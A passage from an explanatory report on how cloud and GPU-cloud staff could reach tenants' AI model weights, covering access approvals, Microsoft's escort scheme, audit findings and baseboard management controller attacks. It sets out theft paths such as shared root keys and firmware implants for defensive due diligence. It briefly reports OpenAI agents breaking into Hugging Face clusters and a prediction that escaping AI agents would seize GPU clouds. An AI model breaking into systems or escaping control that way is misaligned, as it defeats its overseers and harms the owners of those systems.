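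Sensors and management controllers report events such as login attempts, newly inserted devices and opened cases. Software checks the combined reports for dangerous patterns, such as a rack door alarm followed by the opening of a server. It can then shut down sensitive services and wipe their data, disconnect the rack from the network and move the work to other machines. This could clear the weights from a server's memory before a technician who opened it could attach a probe.

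Google's conclusion that an attacker who reaches a machine "can't extract any data" is too strong, because the response works only if the sensors detect the intrusion and the software classes it as high-risk. A technician with an approved repair has a good reason to open both the rack and the server, and the paper does not explain how the system treats such repairs. Google installs the enclosures only in certain situations and checks the identity of attached devices only where the hardware supports it.

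The cables between machines may be easier to tap. Google encrypts traffic between workloads on its cloud infrastructure, but it grants exemptions for high-performance workloads whose traffic stays within the data centre's physical security. A large AI cluster is an obvious candidate, though Google does not say which workloads are exempt. If a cluster were exempt, protecting the data on its cables would depend on the controls over people in the building. Some of Google's servers are in other companies' data centres, where Google adds its own biometric checks, cameras and metal detectors to the operator's security.

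### Which services have the strictest settings

Google applies its strictest settings to what it calls foundational services, such as the identity systems that control who can access everything else. Except during lockouts, nobody can access these services alone, and a security team audits every grant of access. The services also run on dedicated machines, so someone who breaks into a less protected program can't use it to attack an identity service from the same server.

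Google says that many other services also use the highest levels of No Persons and BAB, including the file storage service Filestore, the database service Cloud SQL, Borg, and the Spanner database. It is still working to make the controls easier for other teams to adopt.

These are only examples, but they do not include Compute Engine (rented virtual machines), Cloud TPU (rented Google AI accelerators) or Cloud Storage. A tenant's weights would normally be in one or more of these. It is some reassurance that Borg is included, since whoever controls Borg controls what runs on the machines. But a tenant cannot tell from Google's paper whether the service holding its weights has the strictest settings, and would have to ask.

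### What customers can approve and see

In February 2025, Google set out its rules on staff access to customer data. Employees have no access by default. To get it, they need to be on the right access list, use a trusted device and a physical security key, and give a justification that Google's tools can evaluate.

The paper is inconsistent about the second approver. In one place, Google says that staff cannot access customer data without another person's approval, but its list of conditions requires a colleague's approval only "if required by the tools". That condition resembles the older policy (Google, 2020), under which some tools would require a colleague's authorization. The unconditional sentence may describe the present rule, with the old condition left in by mistake, or some tools may still let an employee access customer data alone. For a tenant with valuable weights, this is worth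 settling in the contract.

Customers can add their own approval step through Access Approval. According to Google's *Overview of Access Approval*, Google's staff must request permission, which an administrator at the customer can grant, refuse or later revoke. Google's *Supported services* lists Compute Engine, Cloud TPU, Cloud Storage and Google's managed Kubernetes service with no caveats, so Access Approval covers the places where tenants usually keep model weights.

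In a time-sensitive outage, Google may approve a request automatically, without giving the customer a chance to veto it. The customer then sees an entry marked as auto-approved. Google switches this off for customers on two of its data sovereignty products, EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications and Sovereign Controls by Partners. Other customers can combine a signing key they manage themselves with Key Access Justifications, so that Google can process a request only if it is signed with that key.

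A companion product, Access Transparency, gives customers a log of what Google's staff do with their data. Google's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists what the log omits, and the same exclusions apply to Access Approval. Google excludes any access that the law forbids it to disclose, such as access under a secret government order. It also excludes access by its standard automated systems, on the grounds that several people have reviewed their code for security and privacy. If an insider got a malicious change past those reviewers, the program could read a customer's data without producing a log entry or a request for approval.

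Tenants can reduce their reliance on Google's staff by using Cloud External Key Manager to keep their encryption keys outside Google. Key Access Justifications gives the tenant a reason for each request from Google's systems to use a key. If the tenant refuses, Google has only an encrypted file. To run the model, however, the tenant must approve the request, which leaves the weights readable on an ordinary host.

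## Microsoft Azure: temporary access and escorted engineers

Each host in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, still has an operating system that staff can administer. It runs in a special virtual machine alongside the tenants' virtual machines. AWS says it removed staff logins from its hosts. Microsoft instead says its engineers have no privileged access to production by default and must request it for a limited time, which it calls zero standing access.

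Microsoft's security policy also forbids staff accounts on customers' virtual machines. On its own, this rule does little to protect model weights, because their safety depends on who can get temporary access to the underlying host.

### How an engineer gets access

An engineer needs a background screening, training and a manager's approval to become eligible to request temporary access, according to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*. The engineer then receives an account with no administrative powers. Microsoft repeats the training every year and the screening every two years, and anyone who misses either automatically loses eligibility.

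When a fault requires more access, the engineer requests a role on particular systems through an internal tool called Lockbox. The tool rejects requests outside the engineer's eligibility and passes the rest to an approver. If the approver agrees, the engineer gets only the privileges the task needs, and the tool withdraws them after a set time. Microsoft ties each grant to an incident or maintenance event, and the incident record must include the reason, the approval and the data the engineer saw.

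The engineer signs in with a smartcard and works from a secure admin workstation, a computer with a fixed set of software where they have no administrator rights. A phished password alone therefore gives an attacker little access. Microsoft also locks the workstations' USB ports, so a dishonest engineer can't simply save files to a memory stick, though someone with enough privileges on the host might be able to send the weights out directly from it.

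It is less clear whether a second person must approve every request. The overview describes an authorized reviewer who approves access. But Microsoft's guide for Azure customers says that software evaluates a request by its scope, the engineer's sign-in and the level of permission, and that the request "might also include" approval by someone such as a support lead. Software alone may therefore approve some requests. If any of those give administrative access to a host, an engineer acting alone could copy a tenant's weights, so a tenant should ask Microsoft which requests need a human approver. Google's description of its own rules is similarly ambiguous.

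Microsoft's account of its technicians has also changed. An October 2024 copy of the overview says that data centre staff have no access to Microsoft's systems through software. A November 2025 description says that technicians who need such access get it only for the operations they must perform. Technicians can also handle storage drives, but Microsoft encrypts the data and keeps the keys from them.

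### What Customer Lockbox leaves out

Tenants can add their own approval step through Customer Lockbox, a feature that extends the internal tool. If an engineer's request requires direct access to customer data, Microsoft emails the tenant's designated approvers, who can read the request and its support ticket before approving or denying it. Approval gives the engineer access for the period stated in the request. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires without granting access.

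The tenant has to turn the feature on for its whole organisation. Miller (2026), an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, says in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft* that the feature is free but requires a Microsoft support plan, which could exclude tenants who buy support from another company. Miller also advises sending requests only to the people responsible for the affected systems, because approvers who receive too many stop paying attention.

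Customer Lockbox covers virtual machines, Azure Storage, the managed Kubernetes service and Azure's OpenAI service, which are the most likely places for model weights. But in June 2025, Microsoft's list of supported services did not include Azure Machine Learning, its service for training and deploying models. Protection for weights there would depend on Lockbox's coverage of the underlying storage and virtual machines.

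In an emergency, such as a major outage, a risk of data loss or an investigation into a security or abuse incident, Microsoft can access customer data without asking the customer, even for supported services. Microsoft says these events are rare and mostly don't require customer data. They are still the obvious time for an insider to act, because urgent access attracts less suspicion during an outage.

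Accidental exposure doesn't trigger a request either. Microsoft's example is a network engineer who records traffic while troubleshooting and captures some customer data. Microsoft says this would rarely expose meaningful amounts, which is plausible for most customers. But a recording made while a server loads a model could contain a large part of the weights if the traffic were unencrypted, and Microsoft says it encrypts network traffic "with some exceptions".

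Legal demands also bypass Customer Lockbox. Microsoft's *Azure for secure worldwide public sector cloud adoption* says the company tries to redirect law enforcement to the customer and, if that fails, notifies the customer unless the law forbids it.

The approval step helps protect crash files. When a virtual machine crashes, a copy of its memory may remain in a file on that machine, and if the machine was running a model, the file could include the weights. Microsoft says its engineers cannot examine these files without the customer's approval. The files typically disappear when Microsoft rebuilds the virtual machine, which it does at least every two months.

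### Engineers in China, escorts in the United States

All of these approvals depend on the second person being able to judge the request. In July 2025, ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, reported on an arrangement in which the second person often could not judge what they were asked to approve.

The US Defense Department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. Microsoft uses engineers around the world, including in China, to maintain its cloud. To reconcile the two, it used "digital escorts", US workers with security clearances who entered commands on the foreign engineers' behalf. These systems held the most sensitive government data below the classified level, including material that directly supports military operations.

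When a system needed maintenance, an engineer in China filed a ticket to take on the work. An escort in the United States picked up the ticket and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as changing a firewall or installing an update, and sent the commands. The escort pasted them into the federal cloud with limited inspection.

Many escorts worked for staffing companies. One, Insight Global, had a team of about 50 that handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China. In January 2025 it advertised a job paying from $18 an hour. The main requirement was a clearance, and technical skills were only "highly preferred" or "nice to have".

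Engineers couldn't enter commands themselves, so escorts entered the commands for them, often without understanding what they did. A malicious engineer could therefore get a harmful command run without an accomplice, through an escort who was doing the job as usual. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious.

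The US government's own standards body already had guidelines for escorts during on-site maintenance. Uncleared or foreign workers could do the work if an escort supervised them, but the escort had to be technically qualified as well as cleared. Microsoft also required its escorts to be cleared, but it largely dropped the requirement for technical skill.

A second person also has to be free to refuse. Escorts formally had that power, since Erickson said that an escort who suspected malicious activity would end the session and file a report. But a low-paid contractor with only a vague doubt would probably have found it hard to do so while an expert waited on the call. One Insight Global escort repeatedly raised the skills gap with Microsoft over several years, most recently in April 2025. The escort said that Microsoft offered thanks each time, and neither company told ProPublica whether it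 had acted.

Training escorts to the engineers' level would have been difficult because the work varied so much. It is easier to reduce what the second person has to judge, as Google does with its narrow APIs. An escort could check that such a tool was restarting the right service, but there is no comparable check for an arbitrary script. Customer Lockbox has a milder version of the same problem, because a tenant's approver sees a reason and a support ticket but may be unable to tell whether the engineer needs the access.

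### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft told ProPublica that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems. It said the escorts were trained to protect sensitive data and in the commands they used. A Microsoft employee in the United States also reviewed requests through the internal Lockbox process. Pradeep Nair, a former vice-president who helped develop the escort concept, said audit logs could reveal problems and called the remaining risk "minimal".

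The Lockbox review could have made up for the escorts' weakness if the reviewer was an expert who read the actual commands, but Microsoft declined to say how the review worked. The audit logs are useful after the event. The Insight Global escort thought that Microsoft would certainly catch a malicious update, but had "no idea" whether that would happen before the update did damage. That uncertainty matters a lot for model weights, which a thief can copy in minutes.

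Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who presented the arrangement to federal officials, argued that the government should treat the cloud no differently from other companies' products. He asked an official whether only US citizens had written the code in those products, and the official couldn't be sure. Foreign engineers do write a great deal of the software that governments use, but a supplier can review and test a product before release, while an escort had to judge a live command on the spot.

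Cost also played a part. Crowley said Defense Department officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud, but that this would have made the move to the cloud prohibitively expensive. He called escorting "the path of least resistance". A former employee who worked on cybersecurity strategy said they had opposed the plan as too risky and that Crowley and another manager dismissed the concern. Crowley did not recall the discussion.

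ProPublica reported no attack by an escorted engineer, but noted that it would be difficult to know whether one had happened. The case is therefore evidence of a weak control, but not of a theft.

### What the auditors and the Pentagon knew

Microsoft said it had told the government about escorting. In August 2025, ProPublica obtained the security plan that the company had submitted to the Defense Department that February. Two-thirds of the way through the 125-page plan, Microsoft wrote that a screened operator would escort any unscreened staff who requested access. The plan did not mention China or foreign engineers, or that the escorts could be contractors. The department's IT agency reviewed and accepted it.

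Kratos, an assessment firm that Microsoft hired and paid, also evaluated the company's controls. Microsoft demonstrated escorting to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee said that the company was paying for the outcome it wanted, which Kratos "vehemently denies". Even an impartial assessor could confirm that a screened escort attended every session and still not know whether the escort understood the commands.

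Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, had also tried to warn the government by complaining to a Defense Department hotline in 2024. The IT agency's inspector general interviewed him, then closed the case and referred the information to the agency's management.

### What changed after July 2025

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department systems within weeks of the first report. ProPublica then found similar escorting in GCC, a separate Microsoft cloud for government customers. Microsoft confirmed it but declined to say whether it would keep using escorts. Engineers in China had also maintained systems for the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments, and the company suggested that it would end that work too.

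Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in July that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access the department's systems. But the following month, the department told ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers might be an acceptable risk for infrastructure support, depending partly on their country of origin. It said they would be able to view systems but not operate them.

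In late August, Hegseth announced a letter of concern accusing Microsoft of a "breach of trust". This is a milder step than the formal notice that can lead to the end of a contract. According to ProPublica, he also opened an investigation into whether the engineers in China had compromised national security, including by inserting code, and ordered a new outside audit of the escort programme.

The department changed its rules in September. According to ProPublica, the new rules ban cloud suppliers from using staff based in China on its systems and require a record of maintenance by other foreign engineers. In December, Congress's annual defence policy law strengthened the ban. According to ProPublica's *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*, Hegseth must bar people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from having direct or indirect access to the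 department's clouds. The word "indirect" matters because escorted engineers do not enter commands themselves. The law also required Hegseth to brief the congressional defence committees by 1 June 2026 and then every year for three years.

These rules reduce the number of governments that can pressure an engineer. They do less to protect against an engineer in a permitted country who takes a bribe. Microsoft also used engineers in India and the European Union for Defense Department maintenance. If such work continues under escort, its safety still depends on how well the escort understands it.

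The new rules also don't apply to the ordinary Azure cloud, where a commercial tenant would normally keep model weights. Microsoft staffs that cloud's support and engineering teams globally and applies the same access controls to employees and contractors everywhere. For Azure Government, its separate cloud for US government work, Microsoft says it commits by contract to limit potential access to systems processing customer data to screened US persons. But the escorts worked in Azure Government, so a tenant relying on that commitment should ask whether it covers people who only dictate commands to an escort.

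## GPU clouds: what operations staff can reach

Amazon, Google and Microsoft limit staff access with tools they built. GPU clouds are usually smaller companies that install standard NVIDIA servers. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracks 323 companies that rent out GPUs, including the largest clouds. Staff access at a GPU cloud depends mostly on whether the provider or the tenant installs and runs the software on the servers.

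### Keeping a cluster running

A cluster is a group of GPU servers joined by a fast network. Tenants usually use Slurm or Kubernetes to start programs on a cluster, rather than starting them by hand on each server. Slurm queues jobs and assigns them to free servers. Kubernetes starts programs packaged in containers and restarts them when they fail.

The provider's staff watch for overheating, memory errors and dropped network links. When a server misbehaves, they take it out of service, repair or replace it, reinstall its software, test it and put it back. In *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) expect good providers to run light tests on idle machines every hour or day and heavier ones every week. The newest racks, which join 72 GPUs into one unit, take more work. After staff replace the part that connects the GPUs, they have to reach the management controllers of 27 trays,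 load matching firmware on everything and reinstall the operating systems. Providers say this takes nine hours to several days.

AWS does comparable work on its Nitro servers through a fixed set of commands. A provider that builds its operations from off-the-shelf tools can easily end up with software that logs in to every server as root, and whoever runs that software can also log in as root.

Tenants also want fast help. SemiAnalysis looks for round-the-clock support with a first response within 15 minutes, so somebody with access must always be on duty. If everyone on a 14-person rota of the kind Czapiński and Wolafka recommend uses a shared root key directly, each of them could copy a tenant's weights alone. If access required a second person's approval, that person would also have to respond within the 15 minutes. A small provider may have only one engineer on duty at night, so a two-person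 rule could require it to hire another.

### Who holds the keys

Many tenants buy a managed cluster, in which the provider installs and runs Slurm or Kubernetes. The Kubernetes control plane is the set of services that decides which server runs each container. Someone with full administrative rights over it can start a container on any server and give it access to that server's disk and processes, which is effectively root access. They can also read the passwords and tokens the tenant keeps in Kubernetes, which may include those its software uses to fetch weights from storage. Slurm carries a similar risk because its program on each server normally runs as root so that it can start jobs as any user.

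Rules can forbid containers with such broad access, though a full administrator can usually change the rules. Some clusters lack these rules. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and gained full administrative rights over several Kubernetes clusters. Those clusters had no rule to reject containers like these, according to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026).

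A managed cluster can also have several layers of administrators. The GPU cloud Nebius gives tenants virtual machines that run on its own internal Kubernetes cluster. It runs a second Kubernetes cluster inside those virtual machines, and Slurm on top of that. A tenant could remove every Nebius account from the inner cluster and still depend on the staff who control the outer one.

A tenant who rents bare metal gets root on the servers, but the provider may keep its own access through an SSH key or an agent, which is a program that reports on the server's health and carries out the provider's instructions. An agent that runs as root and accepts updates from the provider gives staff as much power as a login, because they can send it new code. The tenant can usually find and delete the key or agent, but doing so may break the provider's health checks, and either may come back if the provider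 reinstalls the server.

The most demanding tenants shut the provider out of the operating system. They boot the servers from their own image, add only their own keys and run their own Slurm or Kubernetes. According to Nanos and colleagues, the leading AI developers rent bare-metal servers and generally give the cloud's operators at most read-only access.

They do not specify what the operators may read, which is the important part for model weights because read-only access prevents sabotage but not theft. Operators can use temperatures and error counts to identify a faulty GPU without access to the weights, but if they can read the servers' files, they can copy any weights stored there unencrypted. Even if read access is defined narrowly, the provider still controls the building, the switches and the management controllers.

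This arrangement also requires the tenant to do much of the work it would otherwise pay the provider for. The tenant needs engineers who can tell a broken GPU from a software fault, and it has to cooperate with the provider on every repair. Many customers seem unlikely to attempt this. SemiAnalysis describes its ideal reader as a founder who has anywhere from millions to billions of dollars to spend on computing but has never managed a large group of servers. Such a founder will probably buy a managed cluster and accept the provider's administrators.

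### When two companies hold keys

A GPU cloud provider may not own the servers it rents out. In its 2025 tests, SemiAnalysis looked up who owned the internet addresses of machines it had rented from smaller providers, and often found that the owner was Oracle, CoreWeave or AWS. A tenant of such a reseller may have to trust the staff of both companies.

SF Compute's *Cluster Requirements* show how two companies can divide administrative access to a GPU cluster. SF Compute runs a marketplace for GPU clusters that belong to other companies, and its contracts with suppliers cite the document. The supplier must deliver bare-metal servers without a hypervisor, and SF Compute adds its own virtualisation. It also requires access to the management controllers, so that it can see why a server fails to start, reboot it without filing a ticket, reinstall it between tenants and check its firmware. SF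 Compute also takes administrative control of the software that separates tenants on the GPU network.

SF Compute recommends that suppliers give it separate credentials on a separate management network that only approved addresses can reach. It promises to ask the supplier before installing new firmware, but the tenant takes no part in that approval. These precautions are sensible, but they mainly protect the supplier's equipment from SF Compute.

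A tenant on this marketplace therefore relies on SF Compute's staff, who control the hypervisor, and on the staff of the supplier, which keeps the hardware and must provide technicians around the clock. The server manufacturer's repair staff may also come on site. SF Compute's terms set out much of this, so a tenant can tell which staff to ask about.

### How SemiAnalysis tested GPU clouds

SemiAnalysis rates GPU clouds under the name ClusterMAX. From April to July 2026, it tested 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth for the third edition, and many others more lightly. Nanos and colleagues published their security findings on 30 August, and the full ratings followed on 23 September.

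The testers worked mostly from the customer's side. They ran a program that checks whether a cluster's software is recent enough to include fixes for known flaws. They also checked what they could see of other tenants from their own account, and in some cases they built working attacks from public descriptions of flaws, some more than three years old. Interviews with customers and providers covered what a customer cannot see, such as how a provider manages firmware. SemiAnalysis says it reported every finding to the provider, and that each provider either confirmed a fix in writing or let SemiAnalysis verify it within 90 days.

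A customer can find a provider's key on a server but can't see which employees hold the matching private key, or whether they need permission to use it. The test clusters may also differ from ordinary ones. Before the 2025 tests, some providers installed Slurm for the first time about a week before handing over their clusters, and others patched serious flaws that they had just learned about from SemiAnalysis. Last-minute patches could make a provider look safer than it is, while a rushed setup could make it look worse. Nanos and colleagues withhold the names of the providers with the worst flaws and do not count how many had each problem with staff access, so their findings don't show how common these problems are.

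The ratings themselves provide even less information about staff access. The security questions that SemiAnalysis sent to providers in August 2025 covered certificates, rules for selling abroad, network separation and patching, but not which employees could log in to a tenant's servers. SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* also explains that the firm rates providers relative to each other, so a cloud can earn a high rating by beating its competitors on things that have little to do with insiders.

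SemiAnalysis has commercial interests in this market, since it sells subscriptions, a database on GPU clouds and consulting that includes technical due diligence. *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) states that none of the firm's income from clients depends on the ratings, but alarming findings attract subscribers. The firm also has considerable influence over the companies it rates, because it told providers' customers and investors about the flaws when the providers were slow or confrontational. One of its security criteria asks for "vCluster or similar isolation", and vCluster, which sells that software, uses the mention in its marketing.

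These interests are more reason for caution about the rankings than about the individual findings. The provider itself confirmed the most serious finding about staff access.

### One key for every server

That finding came from a cluster where the testers discovered they could log in as root on the GPU servers. The provider confirmed that it sets up shared root access over SSH across the cluster, and that it can log in to every server with its own infrastructure key, without a password.

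SSH keys come in pairs. The server stores the public half, and anyone with the private half can log in. Logging in with a key instead of a password is normal and usually safer. The danger is that a single private key gives root on every server, so an insider needs to copy only one small file to reach all the weights in the cluster. If several employees share the key, the servers' own logs won't show which of them used it. An employee who leaves with a copy and can still reach the servers over the network can keep using it until the provider replaces the key on every machine.

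The audit does not show where the provider keeps the private key. If on-call staff have it on their laptops, any of them could act alone to steal the weights. Requiring a colleague to approve each use would prevent this.

The provider told SemiAnalysis that the cluster was not fully prepared for production, and that it had left out one of the network's security keys in the rush to hand over the machines. But it described the shared root access as the way it configures the cluster, so the unfinished preparation does not explain that access. The testers also found no active firewall on the servers.

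The same key would be valuable to an outsider who took over an employee's account. After the security findings came out, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever predicted that the next AI agents to escape human control would try to take over a GPU cloud to run more copies of themselves. He offered no evidence that they would do this, but a key that opens every server would make the takeover much easier.

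### Monitoring that could read everyone's data

Providers collect measurements and logs from their tenants' machines, usually in a central database, and show each tenant a dashboard of its own data. One provider gave SemiAnalysis a dashboard that also displayed another customer's machine. The provider corrected this, but the testers then found that the dashboard fetched its data with a credential that could read every tenant's records, so only the display kept tenants' data separate. When they queried the database directly, they found data from banks, telecoms companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

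The credential exposed other tenants to any customer who found it. Anyone at the provider who could read the dashboard's settings could presumably also copy the credential and use it from elsewhere. Controls on who may log in to the tenants' servers would not prevent this.

The exposed data included the names of projects and running programs, the storage used by each directory, and the number of requests that AI models were answering, but no model weights, as far as SemiAnalysis reports. A thief could use this data to identify which tenant ran a valuable model and which directory was large enough to hold it. Logs can be more dangerous than measurements because badly written software sometimes prints passwords or access tokens in them.

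Nanos and colleagues also count it as a common bad design when employees can get privileged access to tenants' logs and dashboards without the tenant's permission. They don't name any providers or say how many do this. Customers of Google and Microsoft can require their own approval for some staff access, but few tenants would want to approve every check of a temperature graph. It would be more practical to let staff see hardware measurements without approval and require permission only for the tenant's logs.

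### Flaws between tenants

Most of the audit concerns what one customer can do to another without an employee's help. The testers broke out of containers on several providers' machines. On one badly outdated cluster, they ran commands inside a second account they had set up as the victim. On another provider's GPU network, they could see 532 names and addresses, including those of other customers. Some providers had left their network of management controllers open to customers.

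These flaws make insider theft harder to investigate, because the provider can't assume that an employee took data a neighbouring customer could also have reached. Some providers also pass machines from one tenant to the next without fully rebuilding them, so an earlier user's keys or software could survive and still give access.

### Network cards with their own processors

Many GPU servers contain a DPU (data processing unit), a network card with its own processors, memory and operating system. Providers use it to run firewalls and keep tenants' networks apart, much as AWS uses its Nitro Cards. By default, the administrator of a server with an NVIDIA BlueField card can reach the card's processors through a private link and install new software on them. On rented bare metal, the administrator is the tenant, whom the card is supposed to restrict. Nanos and colleagues found this link open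 on at least one server after checking only a handful of providers. Reinstalling the server does not clean the card, so one tenant's tampering could affect the next. Nanos and colleagues recommend NVIDIA's zero-trust mode, which closes the link, and reinstalling the card's software between tenants. These measures protect the provider and other tenants, but not a tenant from the staff who administer the cards. To guard against those staff, the tenant needs to decrypt the weights only on the server itself, as with AWS's Nitro Cards.

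### The named providers

The companies that SemiAnalysis rates by name build their clusters differently, and the design determines where their staff's access would be.

CoreWeave, which SemiAnalysis has put in the top tier in all three editions of its ratings, favours bare metal and moves networking and security functions onto DPUs. It once placed several tenants in one Kubernetes cluster, but some years ago gave each tenant its own. This protects tenants from each other but does not limit what CoreWeave's administrators can do. With no hypervisor under the tenant, CoreWeave's staff cannot use one to read the servers' memory. They could still have access through the Kubernetes control plane, any agents on the servers, the DPUs or the management controllers.

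Nebius, which joined CoreWeave in the top tier in September 2026, and Crusoe both use lightweight virtual machines. Their staff can maintain the hardware without an account inside the tenant's system, which is an advantage over a shared SSH key. But the hypervisor's administrators remain a risk, so tenants should ask who can log in to the host as well as who can log in to its virtual machines.

Together is the only GPU cloud that Nanos and colleagues know of that pays outside researchers to report security flaws. The program helps Together find bugs, including ones that would let a customer act as an administrator, but it does little to protect against an engineer whose job includes administrative access.

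Lambda holds a Silver rating. Fluidstack went from Gold in November 2025 to Unavailable in September 2026. In earlier editions, SemiAnalysis used Unavailable for services it could not test. None of these labels indicates how many employees can reach a tenant's machines.

CoreWeave's announcement of its latest rating does not cover staff access either. CoreWeave describes its health checks and performance, and says that nine of the ten leading developers of foundation models use it. Even if true, this is weak evidence for a smaller customer. According to SemiAnalysis, the leading developers insist on bare metal and restrict the operators, so their confidence may rest on terms that buyers of ordinary managed clusters do not get.

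Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of Databricks, a data and AI company and large GPU cloud customer, wrote that he had spoken to "top" GPU clouds that did not understand the basics of separating tenants or securing a data centre. Only one had safeguards strong enough for him to consider it for his customers' workloads, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS And IREN Rally In A ‘Good Day’ For Neoclouds*, which does not name the cloud. Nebius has separately said that Databricks chose its cloud for AI research after a rigorous evaluation. Wendell's criticism is one buyer's opinion, but his complaint about physical security is useful because SemiAnalysis's remote tests could not have checked it.

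### How providers responded

The provider whose flaws exposed the intelligence agency's information fixed them within a week. The provider with the outdated cluster took months and needed several reminders, then solved most of the problem by updating its software and following the vendor's instructions.

In April 2026, another provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword a sentence about the network addresses that testers had been able to see. The team said that the wording could hurt the brand and that engineers had fixed the fault by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis kept the finding and corrected the month of the test. The provider had a fair point if readers took the fault to be current, but customers who rented from it before the fix had good reason to know about it.

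None of these replies explains which employees can log in to tenants' servers, so tenants have to ask. In 2025, Patel and colleagues advised customers to write network separation into their contracts. The contract could also say which employees hold keys to the tenant's machines, whether each has their own key, and whether they need a colleague's approval to use it. It should also say whether the tenant can delete the provider's keys without losing hardware support. A tenant with root access can delete a key in a minute, but a provider that uses the key for health checks may decline to guarantee servers it can no longer inspect.

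## The management controller: control of a server below its operating system

A GPU cloud provider's staff still control a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) after a tenant deletes the provider's SSH key, so the tenant has not shut them out. On a standard server, unlike one of AWS's Nitro servers, anyone with a network connection to the BMC and an administrator's password can log in to it directly.

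### What one login controls

The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets operators manage a server without going to the rack. It has its own processor, memory, storage and list of accounts, and usually runs its own copy of Linux. It starts as soon as the server has mains power and keeps running when the server is switched off.

HD Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, described the management controller's powers at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. According to Moore's *Lights Out*, one login lets an operator switch the server on or off, use its console, update its firmware, and start it from a disk image attached as if it were a USB drive. An operator can use these powers to repair a server that won't start, or to start it in a way its tenant didn't intend.

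Some BMCs can also read the host's memory. Moore cites research from 2019 on an HPE controller that could read and write the host's memory through a 16-megabyte window, with no software or login on the host. Researchers used this access to recover encryption keys from a server locked by NotPetya, a destructive malware. In 2019, another team showed the same ability on Dell's controllers. Memory access is harder on Supermicro servers, because it requires restarting the host and the host's settings can block it.

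Copying a large model this way would be slow. If the BMC's network port ran at 1 gigabit per second, a terabyte would take more than two hours even at full speed. A thief would probably do better to use the BMC to get a shell on the host and send the weights over the host's faster connection.

### Where root and disk encryption fall short

Root access gives a tenant control of the operating system, but the baseboard management controller (BMC) works outside it. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't change the BMC either, because its firmware, settings and accounts are stored on a separate chip.

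In 2023, according to Moore, NVIDIA's security researchers tested how far control of a BMC extends. They studied firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies BMC software to much of the industry, including NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the team found 18 vulnerabilities without the source code and wrote working exploits for nine. One flaw let them run their own code on the BMC before logging in.

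With control of the BMC, the researchers changed the server's startup settings through the remote console and got a shell on the host without a username or password. Secure Boot, which allows only signed software to start, was off on that machine. NVIDIA says someone with control of the BMC could have turned it off anyway unless a password protected the host's firmware settings. The researchers also confirmed that they could disable Secure Boot by writing directly to the chip that stores those settings.

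Most of the 18 flaws matter little to a dishonest operator, who already has a BMC login. Tenants should worry more about how easily the team got from the BMC to the host.

The host's disk was also unencrypted. Encryption would have protected the files from someone who started the server from their own disk image, but a server needs the decryption key every time it starts. If the tenant's administrator types a passphrase through the remote console, whoever controls the BMC may be able to record it. If the server fetches the key automatically, an operator who has altered the startup software may also get it, unless the key service verifies the software requesting it. Disk encryption also does not protect the copy of the weights in memory.

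The tenant's logs may show little of this, because they come from software on the host, and Moore says the host's operating system cannot see the BMC reading its memory. A restart leaves a gap in the logs, but the tenant may mistake it for a hardware fault. The BMC keeps its own log, which the provider controls. On most of the products Moore examined, the firmware lets accounts at the second-highest privilege level clear that log. A tenant could ask the provider to copy each entry immediately to a system that BMC administrators cannot change.

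### What one tenant leaves for the next

Bare-metal servers pass from one tenant to another, along with anything hidden in their firmware. Eclypsium, a firmware security vendor, tested this in 2018 on SoftLayer, IBM's cloud business, and published the results in February 2019 under the name Cloudborne.

The researchers rented a Supermicro server in a data centre that seemed to have few machines of that type, which improved their chances of getting the same one back. They recorded its serial number, marked the BMC's firmware with a harmless one-bit change to a comment, and added an administrator account. They then returned the server and rented others until they got it back.

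IBM's cleaning process removed the extra account but left the altered firmware, the BMC's logs and its root password in place. Eclypsium did not install a working backdoor, but a malicious customer could have left one for the next tenant. The unchanged password is the more direct insider risk, because a former employee who knew it and could still reach the BMC over the network could have used it against later tenants.

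IBM rated the problem as low severity, while Eclypsium scored it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium argued that a BMC has continual access to the host's files and memory and can send data to an outside network. Eclypsium's rating seems more accurate for a server that holds valuable model weights. According to TechRadar's *Researchers compromise bare-metal cloud servers*, IBM responded by reinstalling the factory BMC firmware, erasing the logs and generating new passwords for each customer.

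Six years later, GPU clouds were repeating some of these mistakes. Demirkapi's talk at the DEF CON 33 hacker conference, *Metal-as-a-Disservice* (2025), examined bare-metal providers that serve machine learning customers. According to its abstract, the talk covers real cases in which an attacker could hijack the process that installs servers, plant lasting firmware implants and intercept network data.

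An AI-written review of Demirkapi's talk gives more detail, though it may contain errors. According to the review, he rented GPU servers, took over BMCs by swapping a vendor's tools, and hid backdoors in the firmware of add-in cards, where they survived a reinstallation. He could also run code on other tenants' servers because a provider installed them over an unencrypted network. If that is right, someone on the provider's network staff could tamper with a new server the same way without an account on it.

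*Building cloud infrastructure for AI*, a talk at the FOSDEM 2026 software conference, describes GPU clouds that buy servers, install an image and give the tenant the BMC credentials. The tenant can then change the password, but needs to know whether the provider has kept another account and whether it reinstalled the firmware after the previous tenant left.

### Getting in without a password

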